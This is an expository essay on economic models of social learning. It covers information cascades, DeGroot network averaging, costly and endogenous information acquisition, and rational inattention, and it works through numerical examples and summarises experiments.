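# Initial Beliefs in Social Learning Models: Given, or the Result of Gathering Information Online?

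## How social learning models work

In social learning, people revise their beliefs by watching what others do, seeing how others fare, or talking to them. This happens even when no one intends to teach. For example, patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them, and employers read a long gap in a CV as a sign that other firms have already rejected the applicant. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys thirty years of theory and collects these and many other cases.

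In social learning models, a person combines what she knows with what she infers from other people. Economists have studied this inference more than they have studied where her own knowledge comes from. Most models assume that everyone has a starting belief, or receives a piece of evidence without effort, before learning from others. In practice, people form their starting beliefs by searching, reading, scrolling and asking around. This takes time and attention, and they may do less of it when they expect to learn from others anyway.

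In sequential social learning models, people choose one after another, and each person sees the earlier choices and reasons correctly about the evidence behind them. In network models, people repeatedly exchange opinions with their acquaintances and usually update their own by a simple rule of thumb.

### Choosing in sequence

Sequential models began with two independent papers, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). Later models use the same terms. The state is the unknown fact that people, or "agents", are trying to learn, such as whether a new product is good. The prior is the probability an agent gives the state before receiving any information. A signal is a piece of evidence about the state that may be wrong.

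In a simple example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and agents decide in a fixed order whether to buy it. Each agent receives one free signal, which is right with probability 0.7, and errors are independent across agents. Each agent also sees all earlier decisions but none of the signals behind them, and wants only to buy a good product and decline a bad one. An agent who finds good and bad equally likely follows her own signal.

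Agents revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the product is good divided by the probability that it is bad:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if good ÷ chance of the evidence if bad)

A good signal multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a bad signal multiplies them by 3/7. One good signal and one bad signal cancel, so only the difference between the number of good and bad signals matters. The public belief is the belief anyone would hold based only on the visible record of others' behaviour. It starts at 0.5, or odds of 1.

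The first agent has only her signal to guide her. If it is good, her odds rise to 7/3, a probability of 0.7, and she buys. If it is bad, she declines. Everyone later in the line can infer her signal from her choice.

Suppose the first agent bought. If the second agent also has a good signal, his odds are 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, a probability of about 0.845, and he buys. If his signal is bad, it cancels hers and his odds return to 1. He then follows his own signal and declines. So his choice reveals his signal too.

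Now suppose both bought. The third agent starts from public odds of 49/9. A bad signal lowers her odds to 49/9 × 3/7 = 7/3, which is a probability of 0.7 that the product is good, so she buys. She also buys with a good signal. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from her purchase, the public belief stays at 0.845, and he faces the same problem she did. He buys, and so does everyone after him. Economists call this an information cascade, a run in which each agent ignores her own signal and copies earlier agents, so later agents learn nothing from her action.

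If the first two agents disagree, their signals cancel and the third agent is in the same position as the first. The history therefore matters only through the number of agents by which one action leads the other. Agents still use their own signals while the lead is zero or one. Once it reaches two in either direction, a permanent cascade begins.

Considering agents in pairs gives the probability that the crowd settles on the wrong action. Both signals in a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The signals differ with the remaining probability of 0.42, in which case the process starts again. The cascade begins with the first pair whose signals agree, so it is wrong with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.155.

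An agent who used only her own signal would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so copying helps her, but it leaves most of the crowd's information unused. A cascade forms after fewer than four agents on average, and the chance that none has formed after ten is about 1.3 per cent. Even in a population of a million, the record of choices typically reflects only three or four signals. If agents could see one another's signals instead of only their choices, evidence would accumulate without limit and the public belief would approach certainty.

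The figure of 0.155 depends on what indifferent agents do. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, they toss a coin. A second agent whose signal conflicts with the first agent's choice therefore copies that choice half the time, so two purchases in a row may rest on a single good signal. At the same accuracy of 0.7, the probability of a wrong cascade rises to about 0.247, and watching others raises an agent's chance of being right only from 0.70 to 0.753. According to the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, with the coin toss, observing choices brings less than half the gain of observing signals, however accurate the signals are. Banerjee has his agents follow their own signals when indifferent, as in the example above, because this minimises herding.

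The prior matters more in Banerjee's best-known example. One hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B, and the prior odds slightly favour A, 51 to 49. Ninety-nine have signals that favour B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so she follows the prior and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice, and all one hundred eat at A. Banerjee calls the harm that each follower does to those behind her a "herd externality". He also shows that a large enough population can do better if the first few people are not allowed to see what anyone else chose, because their choices then reflect their own signals.

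Small differences in what agents know at the outset can do similar damage. Suppose the first agent's signal is right with probability 0.71 instead of 0.70, and everyone knows it. The second agent then copies her even when his own signal disagrees, and so does everyone after him. The crowd is right with probability 0.71, compared with 0.845 when signals are equally accurate and indifferent agents follow their own, so improving one person's information makes nearly everyone else worse off. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such an agent a fashion leader and find that a noisy public announcement before anyone has acted can also do harm.

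Once a cascade has started, new public information can only help, and very little is needed to change behaviour. In the worked example, the cascade rests on a lead of two signals. If one bad signal is released publicly, the public odds fall from 49/9 to 7/3, and the next agent who gets a bad signal of her own is again indifferent and acts on it. Because cascades can break this easily, the models explain fads as well as conformity. In the 1992 calculations, with signals of accuracy 0.75, the thousandth agent is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81 if no public signals arrive. One public signal per thousand agents, on average, raises that to 0.86, and ten per thousand raise it to 0.98.

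### Bounded and unbounded signals

In the worked example, no signal can move anyone's odds by more than a factor of 7/3. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that for signals in general, whether agents learn the truth depends on whether such a limit exists. Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how strongly any one of them can favour either state, and unbounded if signals of every strength can occur, however rarely. With two states and a finite list of actions, the public belief converges to the truth with probability one as the number of agents grows if signals are unbounded, but not if they are bounded. Economists call this convergence complete learning.

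Learning fails when the public belief becomes stronger than the strongest possible contrary signal, because no agent then has grounds to depart from it. Choices stop carrying information while there is still a real chance that the crowd is wrong. With some bounded signals, the public belief approaches this point without reaching it, so strictly speaking no cascade occurs, but agents still all end up doing the same thing, which is sometimes the wrong thing.

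When signals are unbounded, learning does not stop. However strong the public belief, some agent may receive a signal that outweighs it, so every choice remains a little informative. If the public belief settled at some level short of certainty, an onlooker would see an endless series of choices, each about as informative as the last, and these would move her belief further. The public belief therefore cannot settle short of certainty.

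A pair of signal distributions from the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrates this. Let the signal be a number s between 0 and 1, with density 2s if the product is good and 2 − 2s if it is bad. An agent with an even prior who sees s then believes the product is good with probability s, so her belief can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. If the densities are instead ½ + s and 3/2 − s, her belief from the signal alone always lies between ¼ and ¾, and if the public belief rose above ¾, all agents would make the same choice whatever their signals.

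With unbounded signals, each purchase in an unbroken run adds exactly 2 to the public odds, so after 49 purchases the odds are 99 to 1 that the product is good and the public belief is 0.99. The fiftieth agent declines only if her signal is below 0.01, which happens about 2 per cent of the time if the product is bad and once in ten thousand times if it is good. Her refusal is therefore very strong evidence that the product is bad, and it lowers the public belief from 0.99 to about 0.33. Because such refusals are so much rarer when the product is good, wrong herds get broken while correct ones mostly survive.

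The same example shows how slow complete learning can be. The odds grow by addition, whereas they would grow by multiplication if the agents could see one another's signals. In some versions of the model, the expected time until the last mistake is infinite. The survey notes that an observer may be unable to tell very slow learning from learning that has stopped. It also notes that no data could distinguish a world where overwhelming signals are extremely rare from one where they never occur, and it treats the choice between bounded and unbounded signals as largely a matter of convenience. That seems right when signals are free, but a small price on signals removes most of the advantage of unbounded ones.

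The theorem has two qualifications. First, the rule that only signals matter, and not agents' preferences, is specific to models with two states. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, a later paper, studies how preferences and information interact when there are more. Second, Smith and Sørensen find that when some agents want what others avoid and nobody can see which type anyone is, it can become impossible to draw a clear lesson from past choices, and each type keeps splitting between two actions forever.

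### Exchanging opinions in a network

In sequential models, each person makes one decision and reasons perfectly. But much of what people learn from each other comes from repeated conversations with a few acquaintances, where it is hard to keep track of who heard what from whom. The usual model for this is the DeGroot rule, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Under this rule, each agent repeatedly replaces her opinion with a fixed weighted average of her own opinion and her neighbours' opinions. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, trace the rule's roots to earlier work in sociology on prestige and centrality.

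In a simple example, three friends wonder whether a product is good. Ada gives half her weight to Ben's opinion and half to Cleo's. Ben gives half to Ada's and half to his own. Cleo adopts Ben's most recent opinion. Before they talk, Ada puts the probability that the product is good at 0.9, Ben at 0.3 and Cleo at 0.5.

| Round | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
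| 2 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 0.475 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.488 | 0.513 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 0.494 | 0.500 | 0.513 |

The opinions converge to 0.5, although the plain average of the starting opinions is about 0.57. Twice Ada's opinion plus four times Ben's plus Cleo's is 1.8 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 3.5 in round 0 and 0.8 + 2.4 + 0.3 = 3.5 in round 1. This total stays the same in every later round because when one person's opinion loses weight in the averaging, another's gains the same amount. When all three agree, seven times their common opinion must equal 3.5. The consensus is therefore 2/7 of Ada's starting opinion plus 4/7 of Ben's plus 1/7 of Cleo's.

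Those fractions are the agents' influence, the weight that each starting opinion has in the final consensus. They depend only on who listens to whom. If Ben's starting opinion were 0.1 higher, the consensus would be 0.057 higher; the same change in Cleo's would raise it by 0.014. Ada and Cleo each have exactly one listener, and each listener gives a weight of one half. Ada still has twice Cleo's influence, because her listener is Ben, whom the others follow closely, while Cleo's is Ada, who has less influence. In general, an agent's influence is the sum of her listeners' influence, each multiplied by the weight that the listener gives her. The agents reach a consensus whenever a chain of listeners connects every agent to every other and opinions do not get caught in a repeating cycle.

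The calculation does not take into account how much Ben knows. His weight in the consensus would be 4/7 whether he had tested the product for a month or guessed. Suppose that each starting opinion equals the truth plus an independent error of the same variance, and that accuracy is measured by precision, which is one divided by the variance. A plain average of the three opinions would then have three times the precision of a single opinion, while the friends' consensus has only 7/3 times.

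Averaging once is sensible if the weights reflect how accurate each neighbour is. The rule is naive because, in later rounds, the friends treat opinions that already contain their own earlier views as new evidence. Golub and Jackson concede that the rule is rigid, since agents never adjust their weights, but defend it as a tractable benchmark. They mainly ask when a large network of such people still becomes accurate, which depends on whether anyone keeps too much influence as the network grows.

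Cascades do not arise in the DeGroot model because agents hear opinions on a continuous scale, so even a slight difference in one opinion changes the average. In the sequential model, a buyer can only say yes or no, so many different beliefs lead to the same visible choice. Banerjee similarly observes that the herd externality disappears when choices fully reveal the information behind them.

Other models keep the careful reasoning of the sequential models but drop the assumption that everyone sees all earlier choices. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, by Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2011), each agent receives a signal, observes the choices of a randomly drawn set of earlier agents, and then chooses between two actions. With unbounded signals, complete learning follows as long as agents late in the line are almost sure to see somebody from the recent past. This condition is mild,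 and something like it is necessary, because if everyone could observe only the first ten agents, nobody could ever learn from more than ten earlier choices. With bounded signals, learning fails in most networks, though Acemoglu and colleagues find exceptions among networks in which chance decides who sees whom. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes how this can work in a related model, where a few agents happen to see no one, act on their own signals, and so keep adding new evidence to the record.

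### What both families take as given

In the buying example, each agent receives one signal from a source that no other agent shares. The modeller sets its accuracy at 0.7. No agent can look for a second signal or decide that getting even one is not worth the effort. These choices affect the results considerably. Raising the accuracy to 0.8 lowers the probability of a wrong cascade from 0.155 to about 0.059. In the DeGroot example, the corresponding inputs are the three opinions in round 0 and their errors. Influence weights determine how those opinions mix, but the model does not explain why Ada began at 0.9 or how much effort went into forming that opinion.

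In his conclusion, Banerjee writes that the assumption of free signals is probably his model's "most serious departure" from reality. He guesses that if signals had a cost, people would free-ride, gathering less information because they could use other people's at no cost, and he expects this to make herding worse. Network models also take as given how many signals an agent starts with, how accurate they are, and where they come from.

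## What an initial belief is, and what makes it endogenous

Economists use "initial belief" for four things: the prior, the private signal, an agent's belief after receiving her signal, and the starting opinion in a DeGroot model. Each is exogenous if the modeller fixes it and endogenous if agents' choices in the model determine it. A model can have an exogenous prior and an endogenous signal, so calling initial beliefs endogenous is ambiguous unless we know which of the four is meant.

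### Four meanings

The buying example contains three of them. The prior of 0.5 is a common prior, meaning that all agents hold it and know that they all do. Each agent then receives a private signal that moves her belief to 0.7 or 0.3.

Her final belief of 0.7 does not show how she reached it. Someone with a prior of 0.3 who receives two good signals also ends at 0.7, because 3/7 × 49/9 = 7/3. Anyone who wants to learn from her belief needs to know how much of it came from signals. Suppose ten people each report a belief of 0.7. If they all began at 0.5 and each received an independent good signal, a listener who also began at 0.5 should put the odds at (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. If all ten have a prior of 0.7 and no signal, their reports contain no evidence.

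The starting opinion in a DeGroot model is the number an agent holds at round 0. Ten DeGroot agents who all start at 0.7 stay there whether the number came from priors or from evidence, since averaging does not separate the two. Some models leave out the prior. *Endogenous Network Structures with Precision and Dimension Choices* (Kumar, 2025) sets each agent's starting opinion equal to her signal. *Exploring Information Acquisition in Social Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines the initial belief as a probability distribution centred on the truth, and agents choose its variance by choosing their level of attention.

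### What agents choose

In *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks*, Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2010) divide opinion formation into three components: priors, sources of information, and the method of combining them. Models of costly information mostly change the treatment of sources. In Ali's (2018) *Herding with costly information*, players share a fixed prior, and each player can pay for an "experiment", a test whose result is evidence about the state. She chooses which test to run, if any, and the cost depends on the test and on how good she is at gathering information. Kumar's agents choose how accurate their signals are and, in an extended version, which of several aspects of the state to study. Kumar calls this accuracy "precision" but defines it as one divided by the standard deviation rather than the variance, as is usual.

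In *Social Learning with Costly Search* (Mueller-Frank and Pai, 2012), agents start with no private information. They face several options, such as brands of phone, and know only the distribution of each option's quality. Examining an option reveals its exact quality and nothing about the others. An agent chooses which options to examine and when to stop, but not how accurate each examination is.

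Agents in these models can choose how well informed to become, but not their prior or what they will find. If an agent's prior is 0.5 and she gets a signal of accuracy 0.7, her belief moves to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability. With a signal of accuracy 0.9, it moves to 0.9 or 0.1. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the more accurate signal spreads her possible beliefs further apart. "Endogenous initial beliefs" therefore nearly always means that agents choose the accuracy or the source of their evidence. In many new models, the modeller still makes that choice. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025), for example, has every agent draw a free signal from the same source, and mentions work on costly signals as a separate strand.

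### Gathering before or after seeing others

In some models, agents gather information before they talk. In Risco (2024), *Network effects on information acquisition by DeGroot updaters*, each agent starts with a free signal and can pay for a more accurate one. She chooses how much weight, between 0 and 1, to give the paid signal, at a cost proportional to that weight. The resulting mixture is her initial belief, which she then averages with her neighbours' beliefs in fixed proportions. Because she knows she will talk to her neighbours, she takes into account what she expects them to have learned, and some agents pay for nothing and free-ride. The initial belief is therefore endogenous in this model.

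The order is reversed in Ali's model and in Mueller-Frank and Pai's, where each agent sees all earlier choices before deciding whether to gather information. How much she gathers depends on those choices, since she has less reason to investigate if her predecessors all chose alike than if they were split. When she starts to learn from others, though, she has only the common prior, so strictly speaking her initial belief is exogenous and only the private evidence she adds later is endogenous. Her successors face a harder inference than in the classic models, because they see her choice but not whether she gathered any information. In the laboratory experiment in *The Choices of Others*, by Bigoni, Boldrini and colleagues, some participants search alone, while others first see a peer's final choice but not how the peer searched.

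People can also have their own evidence first and then decide whether to pay to see what others did. *Who Enters the Record* (2026) studies this order in a setting where the private signal is free and records of past choices are behind a paywall.

An experiment by Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition*, shows that how much information people gather depends on when they receive free information. The 156 participants, mostly students in Guatemala and the United States, guessed whether a jar was red or blue. Both colours were equally likely, and each ball drawn from the jar matched its colour with probability 0.6. Everyone received four free draws and could buy up to five more. The experimenters varied whether the free draws came before the purchase decision, after it, or half before and half after.

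Suppose a participant has seen three red balls and one blue, and will get no more free draws. Red leads by two, so one or two purchased balls can at most produce a tie, and she has to buy at least three for the purchase to be worth anything. If she has instead seen two red balls and knows that two more free draws will follow, her belief is the same, 9/13 or about 0.69, but a single purchased ball could change which colour leads in the final count. In the comparison between participants, people bought at least one ball 53.5 per cent of the time when free draws were still to come and 34.5 per cent of the time when they were not. When the same people faced both situations, the figures were 40.8 and 31.3 per cent. Participants whose evidence was evenly balanced bought less when free draws were still to come.

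The free draws came from the experimenters, not from other participants, but they play the same role as news a person expects to hear from friends. The result suggests that undecided people will gather less information if they expect to hear more later, as theories of free-riding predict, while people who already lean one way may gather more.

### Three cases

Someone who wants a phone might read reviews before trying any out. Reading takes time and she chooses how much to read, so the belief she takes into the shop is endogenous. Whether that is her initial belief depends on when social learning starts. Mueller-Frank and Pai count reading a review as private search, like test-driving a car. But a review is also another customer's report, and if reading it is already social learning, her initial belief is what she thought before reading any reviews.

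In Ali's model, two players who run the same test get independent results, but two people who read the same review share one piece of evidence. If a favourable review raises each reader's belief from 0.5 to 0.7, a third person who treats their beliefs as independent will arrive at 0.845, when the evidence supports only 0.7. Risco's model fits reviews better in this respect, because the signals that different agents acquire are positively correlated.

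Suppose a post about the phone appears in her feed while she is looking for something else. She did not choose to see it, so whatever she believes after a glance is exogenous to her own decisions. She does choose whether to read to the end or check the claims. *Belief patterns with information processing* (Vaccari, 2024) models evidence of this kind, with one part that a person absorbs without effort and another that takes effort to process. The same post can therefore produce an exogenous belief in someone who scrolls past and an endogenous one in someone who stops to read.

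A person with no opinion is harder to represent. In a Bayesian model, she holds the prior and has no signal, and others who know this learn nothing from her. A DeGroot agent must have a numerical belief in round 0, and the others average it in as if it were evidence. Suppose that, of the three friends in the earlier example, only Cleo knows anything about the product, and she believes with probability 0.9 that it is good. Ada and Ben know nothing, so they start at 0.5. Cleo's influence is 1/7, so the consensus is about 0.557, although all the evidence the friends have supports 0.9.

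Kumar points out that the error can be arbitrarily large if the state can be any number and people without information start at zero. To avoid this, Kumar gives each agent a very noisy signal, centred on the truth, about every aspect she does not study. The consensus is then right on average, but these noisy signals get the same weight as good information. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021) instead changes the DeGroot rule so that some agents can start with no signal. Having no opinion can also be endogenous, since a person may have decided the subject was not worth looking into.

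### The argument for endogenous beliefs

The argument that models should let agents gather their own evidence has four premises: (1) taking in online information requires attention; (2) people choose how much of it to take in and from where; (3) this choice depends on things the models vary, such as costs, links and what others know; and (4) this dependence changes the models' conclusions.

Few would dispute that attention takes time and effort. As Vaccari observes, owning an encyclopedia does not mean knowing what is in it. It is less certain that people choose what to take in, because feeds show them much that they never asked for. But people do choose when they clearly have the option. Of the 84 people in the second round of sessions run by Aycinena and colleagues, only two never bought a ball and only two bought in every period. The median participant bought in about 43 per cent of periods.

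There is also good laboratory evidence that the choice responds to costs. For 70 of those 84 people, a higher price significantly reduced purchases. The experiment on timing shows that people also respond to what they expect to learn for free. For links, models make more specific predictions, but these differ. In Kumar's model, agents with more influence on the consensus choose more accurate signals, and their choices do not depend on what others choose. Risco's agents gather less when their neighbours gather more, but only because the paid signals are correlated. If those signals were independent, each agent's best choice would not depend on her neighbours' choices.

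The premise that matters most to theorists is that the response changes conclusions, and a small change to the buying example supports it. Let a right decision be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and let the signal of accuracy 0.7 cost 0.05. The first agent buys the signal because it raises her chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.7. The second agent sees her choice and can be right with probability 0.7 by copying it. If he bought a signal and it agreed with her choice, he would still copy her. If it disagreed, his belief would return to 0.5 and both actions would be equally good. Since the signal can never improve his decision, he does not buy it, and neither does anyone after him. The crowd is right with probability 0.7, compared with 0.845 when signals were free, and even the smallest positive price would have the same effect. Banerjee's guess that costs make herding worse holds here.

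In the classic models, letting everyone see earlier agents' signals would be enough for complete learning, but it may not be when information has a price. In the example with a price, the second agent already knows exactly what the first agent's signal was, and learning still stops because the agents stop gathering information. Ali (2016), in *Social Learning with Endogenous Information*, proves a general result: with free information, learning is always complete if agents can see their predecessors' evidence, but with costly information, the conditions for complete learning are the same whether they can see it or not.

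### Could fixed accuracies do the same work?

A sceptic can reply that the new result does not need the new model. If the first agent in the classic model gets a free signal of accuracy 0.7 and everyone else gets one of accuracy 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, then everyone copies the first agent and the crowd is right with probability 0.7, as before. The same substitution works for any fixed setting, because how beliefs spread depends on how accurate the signals are, not on why agents have them. Lin and colleagues, for example, derive the variance that each agent would choose, but draw the starting variances at random when they simulate a network of 100 agents.

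The objection is correct as long as nothing changes. But suppose that a platform hides the record from the first three agents, as in Banerjee's proposal for large populations. If signals cost 0.05, the second and third agents can no longer copy, so they buy signals too. The fourth agent sees three independent choices and follows the majority, which is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, and everyone after him does the same. In the model with fixed accuracies, the second and third agents still have only their coin tosses. Their chance of being right falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and later agents are right with probability 0.7, as before. Hiding the record therefore helps everyone from the fourth agent on when agents can buy signals, but helps nobody when accuracies are fixed.

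An economist could adjust the fixed accuracies after seeing what happened, but that doesn't help someone decide beforehand whether to hide the record. Estimating the accuracies from data is also harder if people learned from others before they searched. Lomys and Tarantino show that ignoring this learning makes estimates of search costs too high or too low, depending on the kind of data. For instance, a shopper who looked at only one product because a friend had recommended it may appear to have high search costs.

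### What people believed before they looked

The other objection is that a model with costly information explains people's evidence but still needs an unexplained belief to start from, because what people look up depends on what they already believe.

Vaccari's introductory example shows how strong this dependence can be. Two readers have to guess whether A or B is true, and a right guess is worth 1. One initially gives A a probability of 0.7, and the other gives it 0.3. Both receive the same two-part evidence. The first part is free and right with probability 0.6, and the second is right with probability 0.8 but costs 0.1 to examine. The first part favours A, which raises their probabilities for A to about 0.78 and 0.39.

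The second part is worth at most about 0.02 to the reader at 0.78. Even if it favoured B, her belief would only fall to about 0.47, so she would change her guess but gain very little. It is worth up to 0.19 to the reader at 0.39, who is much less sure. He therefore examines it, finds that it favours B, and drops to 0.14. The gap between them has grown from 0.4 to 0.64, although they received the same evidence and both reasoned correctly. By Vaccari's formulas, the second part is worth nothing to a reader who begins above about 0.86 or below about 0.14.

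The example doesn't explain where its two priors come from. One could explain them with an earlier round of reading, but that round would need its own priors. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar accept that any model of opinion formation has to start from some prior. They also write that "there is no good answer" to the question of where Bayesian agents get their understanding of how signals relate to the truth.

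Despite the regress, there is still a case for endogenous beliefs, because it never required explaining beliefs from nothing. A model with costly information replaces an assumption about how accurate people's signals are with assumptions about their priors and costs. This is an improvement if the new assumptions are easier to check, or if they stay the same across settings where signal accuracy changes. Mueller-Frank and Pai argue that they are easier to check, since applied economists already estimate search costs from market data but have no comparable way to measure the accuracy of private signals. Given what Lomys and Tarantino found, this argument holds only if the estimates account for what people learned from others.

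The reply is weaker on priors. Economists often treat priors as harmless because enough evidence will outweigh them, which is sometimes true when signals are free. But when evidence is costly, people with the strongest priors gather the least of it, so their priors can persist. A wrong assumption about priors then also leads to a wrong prediction about who gathers information, which cannot happen in a model where everyone receives a free signal.

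## Choosing how much attention to pay

People who are already fairly sure of something have little reason to look further into it. Much useful information is free but takes effort to absorb. The theory of rational inattention assumes that people choose what to attend to, and how closely, by weighing the benefit of better decisions against that effort. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) uses the idea to explain why economic behaviour can respond slowly to public news.

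*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2023), a review of the work that followed, explains how the theory differs from older models of costly information. In most of those models, the modeller decides which signals are available, such as a single test of fixed accuracy at a fixed price. A rationally inattentive agent can choose a signal of any form, as if she could ask a well-informed friend any question. If she only has to decide whether to buy a product, she will ask whether it is worth its price and will not spend effort finding out by how much.

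### Entropy as the price of attention

To work out the agent's best choice, a theorist must specify how much utility the agent gives up to get each possible signal. This loss is usually assumed to be proportional to the expected reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a belief is the sum, over all states, of each state's probability times the natural logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. Certainty has an entropy of 0, an even belief over two states has an entropy of 0.693, and an even belief over four states has twice that. In these cases, entropy is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the true state, which is one for two states and two for four.

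In the buying example, the prior of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693. A signal of accuracy 0.7 leaves the agent with a belief of 0.7 or 0.3, both of which have an entropy of 0.611, so the signal reduces entropy by 0.082. A signal of accuracy 0.9 reduces it by 0.368, about four and a half times as much, and certainty would remove all 0.693. The cost of attention is this reduction multiplied by λ, the cost per unit.

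Suppose again that a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, but that the agent can now choose any accuracy q. Raising q adds 1 per unit to her expected winnings and costs λ × ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) per unit, which grows as q rises. She stops when that cost reaches 1, where her odds of being right are e^(1/λ). With λ = 1, she chooses an accuracy of 0.731, her attention costs 0.111, and she is left with 0.620, compared with 0.5 from guessing. With λ = 0.5 she chooses 0.881, and with λ = 2 she chooses 0.622. She always pays some attention because the cost per unit is zero at q = 0.5, but she never reaches certainty because it grows without limit as q approaches 1.

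Whether she pays attention depends on her prior. With λ = 1, anyone whose prior lies between 0.269 and 0.731 ends up at one of those two beliefs. Someone who starts at 0.7 ends at 0.731 with probability 0.93 and at 0.269 with probability 0.07. Someone who starts at 0.75 learns nothing and buys. Strong priors therefore persist under this theory, as they do in Vaccari's example of the two readers.

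Sims originally gave agents a fixed capacity, a limit on how much entropy they can remove. Most later work instead subtracts an amount from the agent's payoff for each unit of entropy removed, so agents can pay more attention when more is at stake. Maćkowiak and colleagues defend entropy as a benchmark because it makes models easy to solve and because, when a person can ask any question she likes, it is proportional to the number of answers she needs. They concede that it suits perception less well. Telling 49 red balls from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, but both tasks remove the same amount of entropy.

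### Does attention respond as the theory predicts?

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed New York students screens of 100 red and blue balls and paid them according to how well their choices matched the number of red balls. The students could look for as long as they liked, so any mistakes came from unwillingness to count.

In one experiment, the screen had either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. Students could take a safe option worth 50 points, or a risky one that paid 52 or 55 points if there were 51 red balls and only 30 or 40 if there were 49. They had little to gain from counting, and when there were 51 red balls, they chose the risky option 28.3 per cent of the time. The experimenters then added a third option, worth 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. This made counting worthwhile, and students who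 found 51 red balls now had a reason to take the risky option. When there were 51, students chose it 55.6 per cent of the time. If people's accuracy were fixed, a new option could only take choices away from the old ones. The experiment had just 28 participants, but a model with fixed accuracies can't explain its result, whatever values the modeller gives them.

In another experiment, with 52 students, Dean and Neligh raised the reward for a right answer from 5 points to 95. Average accuracy rose from 67 to 75 per cent. For 81 per cent of the students, the data did not significantly conflict with the idea that they were weighing rewards against some cost of attention. This is a weak test, since it mainly requires that accuracy not fall as the reward rises.

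The entropy cost makes a much stronger prediction, which the data contradict. An accuracy of 67 per cent means odds of about 2 to 1. Under the entropy formula, a reward 19 times as large raises those odds to the power of 19, so accuracy at 95 points should be almost 100 per cent. The averages combine students with different costs, but the same problem appears in individuals. Dean and Neligh compared each student's accuracy at pairs of reward levels. Accuracy rose significantly less than the formula predicts in 66 of 221 comparisons, and significantly more in only 8. In a separate test, 23 students made more mistakes when the number of red balls was close to 50, which also contradicts the formula.

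Attention outside the laboratory also depends on priors. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a field experiment in which researchers answered job and flat advertisements under invented names and recorded whether the recipient opened the applicant's CV or website. Employers gave less attention to applicants from a negatively stereotyped group, while landlords gave them more. Both responses make sense if people look most closely at information that could change their decision. Employers reject most applicants, so they gain little from reading about someone they already expect to reject, whereas landlords accept most applicants and gain most from checking the ones they doubt.

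### A model for online networks

Lin and colleagues apply the theory to people who look something up online and then discuss it on a social network. Lin and colleagues let the state be a number θ. In the first stage, each agent chooses the variance v of her initial belief, which is a normal distribution centred on θ. Errors cost her r·v on average, where r measures how much accuracy matters to her. Effort costs a·v^(−b), where a and b are positive numbers, so a smaller variance takes more effort. She chooses v to minimise the total:

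r·v + a·v^(−b)

Reducing v by a small amount saves her r per unit of variance and costs her ab·v^(−b−1) per unit in extra effort. The total is smallest where the two are equal, which gives

v* = (ab/r)^(1/(b+1))

If a = b = 1, the best variance is 1/√r, so quadrupling the stakes r halves the variance. Agents with r = 1, 4 and 16 choose variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and their effort costs are 1, 2 and 4. A higher b makes agents less responsive. With b = 3, quadrupling the stakes lowers the variance by only 29 per cent.

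The model belongs to the rational inattention literature, but its power-function cost behaves differently from an entropy cost. Maćkowiak and colleagues solve the same problem, with a squared error and a normally distributed state, using an entropy cost. The agent's final variance is then the smaller of λ/(2r) and her prior variance. The table compares the two costs, with a = b = 1 for the power function, and λ = 2 and a prior variance of 3 for entropy.

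| Stakes r | Variance with power-function cost | Variance with entropy cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 (no attention) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

With an entropy cost, an agent who cares little relies on her prior and gathers no information. Lin and colleagues model agents who have no prior, so everyone gathers some information. They say they set earlier experience aside for simplicity. This removes a reason not to gather information that is otherwise central to the theory.

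In the second stage, each agent publishes a random draw from her belief, takes a weighted average of her neighbours' published values and combines it with her own belief by Bayes' rule. The weight she gives to the neighbours' average is her own variance divided by the sum of her variance and the average's variance. Suppose she has two neighbours whose beliefs each have variance 1, and she weights them equally. The variance of their average is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If her own variance is 0.25, she gives their average a weight of 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. If her own variance is 1, the weight is 1/1.5, or 2/3.

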